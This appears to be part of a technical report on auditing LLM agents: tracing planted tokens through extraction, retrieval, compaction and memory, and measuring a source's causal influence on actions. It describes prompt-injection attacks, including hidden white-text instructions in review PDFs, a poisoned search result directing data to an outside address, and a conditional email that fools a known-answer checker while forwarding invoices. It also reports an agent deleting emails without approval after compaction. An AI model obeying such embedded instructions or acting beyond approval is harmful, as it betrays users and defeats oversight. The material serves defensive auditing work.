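A log of searches and tool calls can overstate what reaches the context, since the program may shorten a result before the model receives it. The log can also miss text that the program loads without a search, such as memory notes and instruction files. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the word "harness" for all the code that runs between model calls, and point out that ordinary traces omit what this code changes. The auditor should therefore save the final request just before the harness sends it to the model.

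Earlier records still help find losses. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording the source, a hash (a short fingerprint of the content) and the tool call that produced each piece of text. Comparing identifiers before and after a stage needs no model, so it takes little compute. The logs will contain people's mail, and Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store.

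Later requests also contain the model's own earlier output, so the auditor should find the first item that contains the token and check that it came from outside the model. This rules out the rare case where the model reproduced the string from its training data.

Searching a complete request log for tokens can still miss information that reaches the model. A text search misses a token in a screenshot, and it cannot read the encrypted item that Codex produces when it compacts a conversation. Servers can also cache a model's intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models in which the harness abandoned a line of work and removed its text from the request, but the server kept the cache. The leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions that keep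 the cache after work is abandoned, so an auditor can reduce it by starting each run in a fresh session.

When a product does not show its requests, an auditor can ask the model whether a planted string is in its context. *ContextLeak* uses a query that gives the model a string and asks whether that exact string is in its system information. The auditor should also ask about unplanted strings to measure how often the model wrongly says yes. This is a fallback because it relies on the model's report about its own context.

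### Page extraction and the attribution study

Before a web page reaches the model, a program usually strips out its code and menus, and sometimes a second model condenses what remains. The most detailed test of what happens to tokens at this stage had a different purpose. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, want to trace a harmful agent to the account behind it. The victim can see what the agent does but not whose it is. The company hosting the model can see the account but has no easy way to connect it to the harm. Their protocol connects the two:

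1. An authority, such as a platform's abuse team, plants a token in something the agent will read, for example a reference code in a reply to a scammer.
2. It notes when the agent read the token.
3. It asks the model's vendor to search the requests logged around that time.
4. The vendor finds the matching session and account, and can warn or suspend the operator.

Step 3 is the same search an auditor runs to measure reach. If the authority plants a token where the agent never goes, the result is a miss and nobody is wrongly accused.

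When nothing filtered the agent's input, the vendor's search recovered every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a test server's responses. Fewer tokens survived ordinary web processing. Chocron and colleagues planted tokens in 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, using 30 kinds of placement. Eighteen were structural, such as metadata, comments and hidden elements, and 12 were visible, such as order codes and support case numbers. They then ran the pages through rule-based extractors, conversion to Markdown (a plain-text format), and extraction by a language model.

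Extractors that used no language model kept almost all the tokens whose results the paper shows. Language-model extractors removed more, but every visible token shown still survived more than 60% of the time. The published chart covers only the top eight of the 30 placements, so we can't tell from it how often tokens survived in the other 22.

A separate experiment put a filter between the agent and the web. An agent built on a small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, attacked 15 practice websites to find a hidden flag in each. A second copy of the model rewrote every server response before the agent read it. One version of this filter removed tracking identifiers in general. The other knew that someone might be planting canaries and had instructions to hunt for them. Both had instructions to preserve whatever the site needed to work. The agent solved 46% of the exercises with no filter, 27% with the general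 filter and 9% with the informed one. The share of tokens that got through depended on where they were:

| Placement | General filter | Informed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filename | 90% | 77% |
| Visible identifier | 87% | 70% |
| HTML comment | 58% | 70% |
| Hidden form field | 28% | 50% |
| Metadata tag | 24% | 62% |

The samples are small, with as few as 18 tokens for hidden form fields. Still, tokens in filenames and visible identifiers survived most often under both filters, probably because removing them breaks a link or deletes data the page is meant to show. The informed filter removed more of these tokens and fewer of the hidden ones than the general filter did, and the agent performed much worse with it. That fits the idea that a token is most likely to survive in content the task needs.

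The drop in solve rates is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a small model rewriting whole pages can damage many things besides tokens, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of removing them. Chocron and colleagues also warn that the drop does not protect exact strings from a determined operator, who can reword every identifier and keep the page useful.

The study supports planting an auditor's tokens in visible text, but not necessarily where they survive best. An authority tracing a scammer just needs its token to get through, while an auditor needs one that survives or disappears along with the ordinary text around it. If a filename survives but the paragraph beside it doesn't, the filename overstates how much of the page reached the model. Tokens are therefore better placed in ordinary sentences at random positions. Hidden tokens are useful for testing whether text that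 people cannot see still reaches the model, as many indirect prompt injections require.

The study's percentages also exclude pages the agent never opened. They are what this report calls survival rates for one stage, so 60% in the study is not comparable with a reach of 60% for a whole wiki.

### Splitting and search ranking

A wiki search usually retrieves passages rather than whole pages. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) divides such a system into five stages: optionally rewriting the user's question, converting the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, retrieving passages with similar numbers, optionally reordering them, and producing the final answer. The auditor can search the passages for planted tokens after retrieval and again after reordering. It also helps to save the rewritten question, since a page may rank badly only because the rewriting dropped a word such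 as "visitor".

Splitting errors are hard to diagnose by reading. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a language model checked each stage in order and failed to classify any splitting error correctly, because it had no information about how later stages used the passages. A token makes some of these errors easy to detect. If the extracted page contains the token and no stored passage does, the splitter probably cut through the token. An intact token does not rule out a splitting error, because the cut may have separated it from the sentence that gives the passage its meaning.

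Ranking tends to cause the largest loss, and much of that loss is normal. The best measurements come from researchers who plant documents in a collection to find out whether someone else's system has copied it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 studies on protecting retrieval systems and found that 18 mainly measured whether a system had used a collection.

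*SentinelRAG* (Kwok, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports clear error rates for one method of planting documents. The owner of a collection adds 50 documents about things that do not exist, such as a drug called Xylophine-9, and then asks the suspect system about them. A language model judges whether each answer matches the planted fact. The paper tests the method on four collections of between 2,900 and 8.8 million documents, with four different models writing the answers.

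On systems without the planted documents, at most 1.0% of answers matched, with 200 questions for each combination of collection and model. With RAG-WM, an earlier method that invents connections between real things, up to 29% matched. Because chance matches are rare, a few questions are enough to detect a copied collection. Kwok and colleagues assume a chance-match rate of 2%, slightly above the highest they saw. At that rate, two matches in four questions would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. With four questions, the test identified copied collections more than 99% of the time.

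Individual misses were more common. In the main test, between 39 and 49 of the 50 planted facts came back, depending on the collection. When a model paraphrased the retrieved text first, the range fell to 26 to 47. A partial copy is also harder to detect. If a system has taken a tenth of the collection, it holds five of the 50 planted documents on average. The test requires five matches, and Kwok and colleagues put the chance of getting them at 56%.

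These results come from questions written to retrieve the planted documents. The same paper also ran all of each dataset's ordinary queries, to see whether a thief could find the planted documents by deleting whatever no query retrieves. Comparing the two shows how much the choice of tasks matters:

| Collection | Planted facts returned by targeted questions | Planted documents in the top five for any ordinary query |
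|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 47 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| FiQA (finance) | 49 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| MS MARCO (web pages) | 39 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| HotpotQA (encyclopedia) | 46 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Kwok and colleagues did not want ordinary queries to retrieve their documents, so the contrast is stronger than it would be for real pages. But real documents often went unretrieved too, with 87% on MS MARCO and 96% on HotpotQA never appearing in the top five for any query. A reach of 10% for a large collection may therefore mean only that most of its pages were irrelevant to the tasks.

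Targeted questions are still useful as a positive control. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes an auditor who uploads marked documents to their own account, asks questions that match them, and checks that the system retrieved them. If such questions don't retrieve a token, the source may be disconnected or the search broken. If they retrieve it but ordinary tasks don't, the path works and those tasks rarely use it.

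In *Rent-a-RAG*, Goultiaev Tolstokorov, Mouratidis and colleagues (2026) object to special planted documents for the same reason: a system may never retrieve them in normal use. They instead reword existing documents so that the meaning of each sentence shifts slightly in a secret direction, then look for the same shift in the system's answers. In their main test, they detected unpaid reuse within 23 answers every time. An auditor who can read the requests can use a simpler method, adding a short string to existing pages. This marks the pages and largely keeps their place in the rankings, which the auditor can check by running the same searches before and after.

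### Truncation and summarising

Programs often limit how much of a page or search result they pass on. A fixed limit is easy to detect by placing tokens at the start, middle and end of a long page. If only the end token goes missing, and this also happens on other long pages but not on short ones, the program is probably cutting text at a fixed length.

Summaries lose information less predictably. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, compress 2,000 facts about drugs to about 1/37 of their original length. Afterwards, the model could answer questions about 40% of the facts. For the other 60%, it responded that it did not have the information and made nothing up.

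They also tested repeated summarising, which is closer to what a long-running agent does. They put 20 unusual project rules, such as a limit of seven retries, into an 88-turn conversation and compacted it three times. The summaries kept 91% of the rules after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three, so the largest drop came in the second round. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found the same pattern when agents passed on rules they had worked out themselves, with most of the loss at the second hand-over. A test with a single compaction can therefore make a system look much better than it is, and an auditor should run at least some tasks long enough to cause two or three compactions.

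An agent may still perform its task well after losing a fact or rule that the auditor cares about. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports no meaningful change in task performance when two models with very large contexts compacted their work earlier or later. But *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent told to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until the user said so. It obeyed until its context was compacted, then deleted emails without approval. According to Shah and Kathrotia, summaries in that paper's benchmark kept only 17% of such side instructions on average.

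For each token, the auditor should record separately whether it appeared in any request and whether it was still in the request that produced the final action. A token that arrived at step 3 and was removed by a compaction at step 40 did reach the context, but it was no longer there when the assistant wrote the email. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that whatever a compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session. The assistant can still retrieve the token by searching the wiki again, and the log will show that as a new arrival.

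### Memory and hand-overs

Memory can carry a token from one session to a later one, but the token can be lost at two more steps. The assistant may read a tagged page without saving the token in a note, and the program may not load that note in the later session. The auditor therefore needs to search the memory store after the first session and the requests sent to the model in the second. If the assistant saves ten of 40 tokens in notes and the program later loads four of those ten tokens, the writing rate is 25%, the recall rate is 40%, and reach across sessions is 10%.

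A token can also travel further than the auditor expects if the agent saves it and recalls it later. Shah and Kathrotia cite a web agent that read a manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden in it, and recalled them later on other websites. By then the page was no longer in the context, so a test limited to one session would not have detected the connection.

When the assistant delegates to the travel agent, the auditor needs the travel agent's requests as well, because the travel agent's program may shorten the assistant's message and remove the token before its model reads it. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) found that hand-over summaries tend to keep the facts that the next agent needs to act and drop short limits on their use, such as "for the scheduler only". A tag like "Ref q7rz2lmx" is more like one of those limits than a needed fact, so a hand-over test, like a compaction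 test, should pair it with a useful fact such as a made-up hotel entrance.

### Where to put copies, and what to do about paraphrase

Tokens planted in the same page need different strings, just as tokens in separate sources do. Useful positions are the title, the first paragraph, a table, and the end of a long page, because extractors and length limits affect these differently.

The auditor can also insert tokens partway along the route, for example by adding a fresh token to a search result during a test run, just before the program prepares it for the model. If this token arrives and the one in the wiki page does not, the loss happened earlier. If both are missing, something after the search is removing text. Where a system keeps no intermediate logs, the auditor can locate a single fault among eight stages in three runs by inserting a token at the midpoint of the remaining stages each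 time.

Exact matching misses reworded text, so the auditor should start with an exact search and then loosen the criteria. Ignoring capitals, spaces and hyphens recovers strings that a program has reformatted. The auditor can then search for a distinctive detail that normally survives rewording, such as the desk number in the false visitor rule. The last resort is a classifier that looks for the meaning of the planted passage, which will produce both false positives and false negatives.

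Chocron and colleagues planted combinations of five general properties, such as a page's purpose and style, and trained classifiers to find them. When a web page needed at least four of the five properties to count as marked, the classifier recognised 96.9% of marked pages and wrongly flagged 10.6% of unmarked ones. Rephrasing the pages lowered recognition only slightly, to 96.2%. For conversations, which needed at least three properties, the classifier recognised 96.4% of marked ones and wrongly flagged 1.5% of unmarked ones, but rephrasing lowered recognition to 83.1%. The marked web pages were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to recognise.

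An auditor who knows these error rates can correct for them. If the classifier flags a share f of the tagged items, recognises a share t of those that really arrived, and wrongly flags a share e of those that did not, then

estimated reach = (f − e) / (t − e).

If a classifier flags 50% of items, correcting for the web error rates measured before rephrasing gives an estimated true reach of about 46%. This correction assumes that the error rates also apply to the auditor's own documents, so the auditor needs to test it on those documents first. The report should list exact matches separately from matches by meaning, because readers can check exact matches by looking at them.

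### A worked example

Suppose the auditor tags 200 randomly chosen wiki pages, each with one token at a random position in its visible text, and runs 300 past requests through a test copy of the assistant. The search results contain 120 of the tokens and the model requests contain 90. Reach is 90/200, or 45%, and 75% of the retrieved tokens survive to the context. Checking the earlier stages gives the full picture:

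| Checkpoint | Tokens present | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in wiki pages | 200 | |
| Text extracted from the pages | 196 | 98% |
| Stored passages | 194 | 99% |
| Search results | 120 | 62% |
| Model requests | 90 | 75% |

If the 200 pages represent a much larger wiki, the 95% confidence interval for reach is about 38% to 52%. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater because one search can retrieve several tagged pages at once, so their tokens tend to be present or absent together.

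The largest loss is at the search stage, where 74 tokens drop out. To find out why, the auditor asks one targeted question about each of the 74 pages. If 70 of the pages then appear, the search can find their passages, and they weren't relevant to the original tasks. The other four need further investigation because the search may be unable to find them.

The 30 tokens lost after the search are more suspicious, because the search tool returned those passages as relevant but the model never received them. The auditor sorts them by position, passage length and rank in the results. Suppose 27 of them were in results ranked sixth or lower, and every token that reached the model was in the top five. The program probably passes on only five results. The other three were in long results that the program summarised before passing them on, and the summaries contain the substance of the passages but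 not the tokens.

Sorting suggests a cause but does not prove it, since low-ranked passages may differ in other ways. The auditor can test the explanation by raising the limit to ten results and repeating the same searches. If all 27 tokens now arrive and nothing else changes, reach rises to 117 of 200, or about 59%. The auditor would still need comparison runs to learn whether the extra passages change what the assistant does.

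### A token from a disconnected source

While searching the same logs, the auditor finds a token from the old staff handbook, which the office believes it disconnected from the assistant in September. Even a single match shows that some handbook text reaches the context, though perhaps very little, because a 16-character random string almost never appears by accident.

The request log shows which item first contained the token, which usually narrows down how the text reached the context. A memory note suggests that the assistant read the handbook before September. A reply from the travel agent suggests that the second agent still has access. A wiki passage may mean that a colleague pasted part of the handbook into the wiki. If so, the disconnection worked and the text came in by another route.

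If the item came from the search tool, the tool may still be using an old index or checking permissions too late. Liu and colleagues describe a common design that fetches the best passages and then removes the forbidden ones. In one study they cite, this design exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of the basic queries. The auditor should check whether the token appears in the request to the model, since a token found only in the search tool's internal results doesn't count as having reached the context.

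A fresh token helps distinguish a live connection from an old copy. The auditor adds a new string to the handbook, waits until the search index would normally have updated, and repeats the task that produced the match. If the new string appears, something is still reading the handbook. If only the old one appears, the likely source is a stored copy, such as a memory note or an outdated index, and disconnecting the handbook again will not remove that copy.

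## Testing whether a source changed what the agent did

A token in the request log shows that a passage reached the model, but not that it influenced what the agent did. A passage can influence the agent's actions in two ways, which leave very different traces.

In **explicit flow**, the agent copies content from a source into its output, sometimes after rewording it. For example, the assistant might copy a street address from the Lisbon client's message into a calendar entry. In **implicit flow**, the content determines which action the agent takes without appearing in its output. For example, if a wiki page says that meetings abroad need a manager's approval, the assistant might send the manager a two-line request that quotes nothing from the page. A search of the assistant's output would find the address but miss the effect of the wiki page.

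Real cases often mix explicit and implicit flow. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) illustrates implicit flow with a poisoned search result that tells an agent to submit its findings to an outside address, and the agent complies. Under the paper's definition, implicit flow leaves no fragment of the source in the action's details, but the agent copied the attacker's web address into the call. The choice of tool was therefore implicit flow and the address was explicit flow, so a search for the address would have caught this attack.

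### Planting a mark and looking for it

The simplest way to test whether a source influenced an agent is to plant a harmless instruction or made-up fact in the source and check whether it affects the output. For example, if a page contains a false rule sending visitors to desk 47 and the assistant's directions mention that desk, the assistant almost certainly used the page. The planted text must lead to output that the agent would practically never produce without it.

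Academic conferences have run this test on tens of thousands of documents. Researchers referee one another's papers, and some upload the paper to a chatbot and submit what it writes. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, use indirect prompt injection to catch them:

1. For each paper, the organisers draw a phrase at random from a long list.
2. They hide an instruction in the PDF, for example in white text at the end, telling a language model to include that phrase in its review.
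3. They search each review for the phrase they drew for it.

Rao and colleagues tried three kinds of phrase. The table shows the share of reviews generated by models from 2024 and early 2025 that contained the phrase when the instruction was planted in white text. It also shows the share of those phrases that survived when another model paraphrased the review. The last column is calculated from their counts of phrases in 28,028 real reviews from a 2024 conference, none of which had a planted instruction.

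| Hidden request | Possible phrases | Appeared in review | Survived paraphrase | Expected wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open with an invented citation | 109,989 | 95–100% | 94–100% | 0.006 |
| Open with a set phrase | 1,200 | 80–96% | 0% | 0.3 |
| Use a rare technical term | 1,000 | 45–95% | 81–95% | 133 |

The random draw is what protects honest reviewers. Suppose a person wrote a review that happens to contain v of the W phrases on the list. The organisers drew the phrase without regard to what the reviewer would write, so the chance that it is one of those v is v/W. Adding this up over all reviews gives

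chance of any wrongful flag ≤ (v1 + v2 + … + vn) / W.

This holds however people write, so a reviewer whose style resembles a chatbot's faces no extra risk. Together, the 28,028 reviews contained about 700 of the 109,989 possible citations, or about 0.6%. Technical terms work far less well, because an average review contained nearly five of the 1,000 on the list, even though these were the least common keywords from that conference's papers.

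The usual correction for testing many reviews divides the permitted error equally among them. With a limit of 5% and 28,028 reviews, each test could have at most about a 1 in 560,000 chance of error. A phrase drawn from 109,989 candidates has at least a 1 in 109,989 chance, so no review could ever be flagged. Rao and colleagues instead set a limit on the sum in the formula. If the sum exceeds the limit, they drop the reviews with the most candidate phrases, or the phrases that occur in the most reviews, until it no longer does. They do this before looking at which phrases they drew. With 100 machine-written reviews mixed in, the citation test caught all 100 at a 1% limit and 92 at a 0.1% limit. The technical-term test caught none at 1%.

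The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used the method in 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that the organisers drew two phrases per paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The search flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. Someone checked each review by hand, in case the reviewer had only noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. The conference then rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of these reviewers. The organisers estimated the probability of even one wrongful flag at 1 in 10,000.

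*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that the method missed a great deal of language model use. The flagged reviews were about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 written under the ban, but 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said in an anonymous survey that they had used a language model. These figures don't give a miss rate, because one counts reviews and the other counts reviewers who chose to answer. The survey also excluded people the conference had already caught.

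Models that ignored the instruction explain little of the gap. If a fifth of them ignored it, the corrected rate would be 1.9% instead of 1.5%. More likely, most uses of a chatbot never put its wording into the review. A second group of reviewers were allowed to use language models to understand papers and polish their own text. In that group, 91.5% reported using one, but the same search flagged only 2.9% of reviews. Reviewers could also have removed the phrases, since the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

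The phrases therefore detect only cases in which a model reads the PDF and the model's words end up in the review. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) applies the idea to homework and notes a similar limit, because a student who retypes the question never gives the chatbot the hidden instruction.

NeurIPS, a later machine-learning conference, may have weakened the statistical protection. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that it used phrases such as "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write. One researcher found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the phrases did not vary between papers either, the random-draw argument gives no protection, and the test's reliability depends entirely on how rarely people write those words. The organisers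 would not discuss the details.

An agent auditor can use the same random draw by picking the desk number in the visitor rule at random from 90 numbers before each run. If the assistant names a desk for a reason unrelated to the rule, the chance that it matches the drawn number is at most 1 in 90.

The mark can also be a choice among true facts, which avoids giving anyone false information. *SemTrace* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of mark. The owner of a paper picks 24 facts from it that reviews rarely mention, arranges them in 12 pairs, and hides an instruction to mention a particular fact from each pair. A second model reads the review and decides which fact in each pair, if either, the review supports. Reviews of the marked papers supported one fact in about 11 of the 12 pairs, and more than 99% of those facts were the assigned ones. Reviews of unmarked copies supported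 one fact in 1.3 to 1.5 pairs. After a neutral paraphrase, the test still detected 68% of marked reviews in one set of papers and 92% in another, with no false alarms.

The review tests all depend on the model following an instruction. To test whether the agent relies on a source for information, an auditor should plant a fact with no instruction attached.

### A secret that should come back

A hidden phrase signals influence when it appears, but an older check, usually called known-answer detection, uses a mark that should appear every time and treats its absence as the signal. Before the assistant acts on an email, the program gives a model a random secret followed by the email, and asks it to repeat the secret and ignore the email. The program treats the email as safe if the model repeats the secret. Otherwise, the model has probably followed an instruction in the email.

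The main criticism is that the check and the agent's real work are different tasks, and an attacker can write separate instructions for each. In an email, the attacker can tell a model asked to repeat a code to repeat it, and tell any other model to forward the user's invoices. The checking model then returns the secret *because* it followed the attacker's instructions. A longer secret doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't need to know it. Using a checking model that is especially easy to hijack doesn't help either, because it will follow the conditional instruction more reliably.

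The check also detects only text that takes control of the model. A false visitor rule could change the directions in the assistant's next email without stopping a model from repeating a secret. Auditors can use a missing secret as an easy hint about which messages to test properly.

### Comparing runs with and without the passage

A planted mark shows that a source influenced the agent when the agent would never produce the mark otherwise. But many actions that matter to an auditor also happen without the planted text. In 2025, readers found hidden requests for favourable reviews in several published manuscripts. *Publish to Perish* (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, copies of such papers without the hidden requests, five times each, and it still wrote positive reviews. A positive review of a copy with the hidden request therefore doesn't show that the request caused it.

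The auditor can test whether a passage changed what the agent did by randomly including or omitting it in each run. Before the runs begin, the auditor writes down which action counts, because an assistant has many possible actions and some will differ by chance. If the auditor compares 20 unrelated actions at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one spurious difference is about 64%. The auditor should also mix runs with and without the passage over time, since the provider might update the model halfway through.

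Suppose the wiki contains a note saying that the office manager likes to see mail to foreign clients, and the action is copying the manager on the reply. The assistant does so in 46 of 200 runs with the note and 10 of 200 without. The estimated influence is the difference between the two rates:

46/200 − 10/200 = 0.23 − 0.05 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points.

The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves this estimate, is

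√(0.23 × 0.77 / 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.034.

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is about 11 to 25 points. Zero is well outside it, so chance is a poor explanation.

The result is weaker evidence about any single email. About 10 of the 46 copies would have been expected without the note, but nothing identifies which ones. The note might also have stopped the assistant from copying the manager in a few runs. If the two rates are exact, the note caused the assistant to copy the manager in between 18% and 23% of runs. So for an email from the first group that did copy the manager, the probability that the note made the difference is between 78% (18/23) and 100%.

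The result also depends on where the auditor removes the note. Deleting it from the wiki measures the average effect of having it there, including in runs where the assistant never retrieved it. If the note reached the context in only 60% of the runs where it was in the wiki, and has no effect otherwise, the 18-point average effect implies an effect of 18/0.6, or 30 points, when it does reach the context. Similarly, in the ICML trial, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and found almost no effect on paper scores. Some reviewers broke the ban, so the trial measured the effect of the policy, not the effect of using a model.

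Deleting the note can change what else the assistant reads, because the search tool may return the next-best page in its place. An auditor who wants to measure the effect of the text alone should replace the note's text in the search result just before the model receives it, and leave everything else unchanged.

#### Variation between runs

If the assistant copies the manager 23% of the time, two runs with the same context will differ on whether to copy the manager about 35% of the time (2 × 0.23 × 0.77). One run with the note and one without would therefore often differ even if the note had no effect.

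Fixing the random seed only partly controls for chance differences between runs. Zhang and colleagues sensibly used the same seed for each pair of marked and unmarked reviews, but a different context changes the probabilities from which the model draws each word, so the two runs can diverge early for reasons unrelated to the passage's meaning.

Smaller effects take more runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the action's rate from 5% to 23%, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs roughly 55 runs in each group. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 runs in each group. If the action never occurs in 200 runs with the passage, the auditor can be 95% confident that its rate on those tasks is below about 1.5%.

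Repeating a few tasks many times gives less information than running a different task each time. Suppose each group of 200 runs consists of 20 tasks run ten times each, with different tasks in the two groups, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as it would be if the runs were independent, and the interval widens to about 5 to 31 points. Running every task in both groups removes much of this problem. The auditor can then compute the interval by resampling tasks, keeping each task's runs together, as Zhang and colleagues did with papers.

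#### When the token causes the effect

A planted token can itself change the outcome. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, told The Transmitter that he initially rejected a paper because he found a hidden instruction in it and thought the paper's authors had planted it. He withdrew the objection after finding another in a second paper.

Smaller changes in wording can matter too. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reworded paper abstracts without changing their scientific content. The strongest attack raised Gemini 3 Flash's average rating by 1.31 points on a ten-point scale and GPT 5.4 Mini's by 0.88. These rewrites were adversarial, so ordinary rewording would probably matter less. Still, if an auditor rewrites a page to fit in a token, any change in the agent's behavior may come from the rewording rather than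 the token.

A randomised comparison doesn't need a token, because the auditor already knows which runs had the passage. The cleanest design compares runs with the original page to runs without it, and uses a token only in separate runs that measure reach. If the token has to be on the page, a third group of runs with the original wording shows whether adding the token changed the action.

The choice of replacement text also matters, because a blank result or a placeholder such as "No relevant information found" may prompt the assistant to search again or ask the user for help. A page of similar length on a neutral subject is often better, and testing several such pages shows whether the result depends on which page is used.

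### Removing passages when several may matter

An auditor often wants to know which of the many passages in the context led to an action. The natural method is to remove them one at a time and see what changes. This gives misleading results when passages depend on each other, as when the wiki and an email both give the office's closing time, or when a web page contains an instruction to follow the steps in a separate note. The table gives invented rates at which the agent states the closing time and follows the steps.

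| Passages present | Same fact in both | Instruction split between two |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 96% | 40% |
| First only | 95% | 2% |
| Second only | 94% | 2% |
| Neither | 10% | 2% |

Removing either copy of the closing time changes the rate by one or two points, which makes both look irrelevant, although together they account for 86. With the split instruction, removing either half costs 38 points. Adding those up gives 76, twice the total effect. The auditor can measure the interaction directly as

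(both) − (first only) − (second only) + (neither),

which is −83 points for the repeated fact and +38 for the split instruction. A value near zero would mean that the separate effects simply add up.

Testing every combination soon takes too many runs, since ten passages have 1,024 combinations. A common compromise is to include each passage at random in about half the runs and fit a regression that estimates each one's effect. Every run contributes to every estimate. With 400 runs and ten passages, each passage is present in about 200 runs and absent from about 200, whereas removing one passage at a time splits the same runs into 11 groups of about 36. However, the agent works with half its usual context, so the estimates may not describe its normal behaviour. A simple regression also assumes that effects add up, unless the auditor includes terms for pairs that might interact.

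*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) describes MELON, a defence that needs less computation because it reruns the agent only once, with key data hidden, and compares its behaviour in the two runs. The paper gives MELON's false alarm rate as 9.28% and notes that it doubles the computation. That may be acceptable for deciding whether to stop a suspicious payment, but a single comparison cannot estimate how much a passage changes the rate of an action.

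A rerun should begin just before the source being tested first entered the context, with a fresh session and a copy of memory from that moment. Suppose the assistant reads a web page at step 3, asks the travel agent for a quote at step 4 because of it, and writes to the client at step 9. If the auditor deletes the page only from the request at step 9, the quote is still there and the email may not change. The auditor could then wrongly conclude that the page had no effect.

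### Reconstructing influence from the record

Comparison runs need a working copy of the agent and a repeatable task. An auditor investigating an email the assistant sent last month may have neither. Cai and colleagues' system, NeuroTaint, instead uses the execution log, which includes tool calls, their results, memory operations and the model's intermediate reasoning.

NeuroTaint keeps a provenance graph in which each tool call is a node. The node holds the tool's name, the call's inputs, the session, and labels for the untrusted sources behind its content. Each connection between nodes records which label was passed along, how NeuroTaint detected this, and with what confidence. When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it and writes the graph to disk, so a later session that retrieves the note also retrieves its labels. In one of the paper's examples, an agent saves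 a confidential revenue forecast on the first day and puts the figure in a report on the fourth, and the graph connects the report to the saved forecast.

Retrieving labelled content raises no alert. The system waits until the agent does something with an outside effect, then looks for copied content in four ways, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Planted token.** NeuroTaint appends a unique string to each source's text and looks for it in the action.
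2. **Shared wording.** It measures the longest sequence of text common to the source and the action, divided by the length of the shorter one, and flags 15% or more.
3. **Similar meaning.** It scores how close the two texts are in meaning, as a wiki search does, and flags a similarity of 0.60 or more. For content retrieved from memory or a document search the threshold is 0.85.
4. **Similar fragments.** It splits long sources into pieces and compares each one, so that a planted paragraph doesn't get lost in a long page.

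Cai and colleagues justify the first step by saying that a string at the end survives most summaries that cut off the end of long documents, but such a cut would remove the string first. The second step depends on the shared text being continuous. If gaps were allowed, almost any short English message would share more than 15% with a long page, just from common letters or words.

If none of this finds copied content, the system tests for implicit flow. It replaces the source in a copy of the history with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action. If there are several sources, it replaces them one at a time, so it has the difficulty with repeated facts described above. It reports two sources together if it judges that they jointly caused the action. According to the prompt printed in the paper, the model predicts what the agent would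 do, although the paper at one point describes this step as querying the agent again. The agent is not actually rerun for comparison, so the result is only a prediction, and the confidence score is the model's own estimate.

#### The benchmark

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, covering 20 agent frameworks. The untrusted source is supposed to affect the action in half of the scenarios and not in the other half. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and counted it as flagged if NeuroTaint flagged at least three runs.

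| Scenario | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Source should affect the action** | | |
| Copied token | 15 | 15 |
| Other copied wording or fragments | 60 | 60 |
| Content reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 |
| Content carried by memory or another agent | 30 | 28 |
| Implicit flow | 40 | 37 |
| Other | 13 | 12 |
| **Source should not affect the action** | | |
| Source and action both present, no flow | 140 | 1 |
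| Ordinary clean runs | 40 | 0 |
| Same topic, no flow | 14 | 14 |
| Answer available from general knowledge | 6 | 1 |

Overall, the system flagged 203 scenarios, 187 of them correctly (92.1%), and found 187 of the 200 it should have flagged (93.5%). FIDES, an existing system that mainly tracks whether data could have travelled from a source to an action, scored 50.5% and 54.0% on the same measures. On two older benchmarks for unsafe behaviour, the systems performed almost identically. The audit added an average of 0.25 seconds per run after the agent finished, and each question to the judge used about 457 tokens.

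The most worrying result is the 14 false alarms in 14 same-topic scenarios. Such scenarios make up only 7% of the benchmark's negative cases, but nearly everything an office assistant reads is on the topic of its reply. This kind of false alarm could therefore be much more common in ordinary use than the overall figure suggests.

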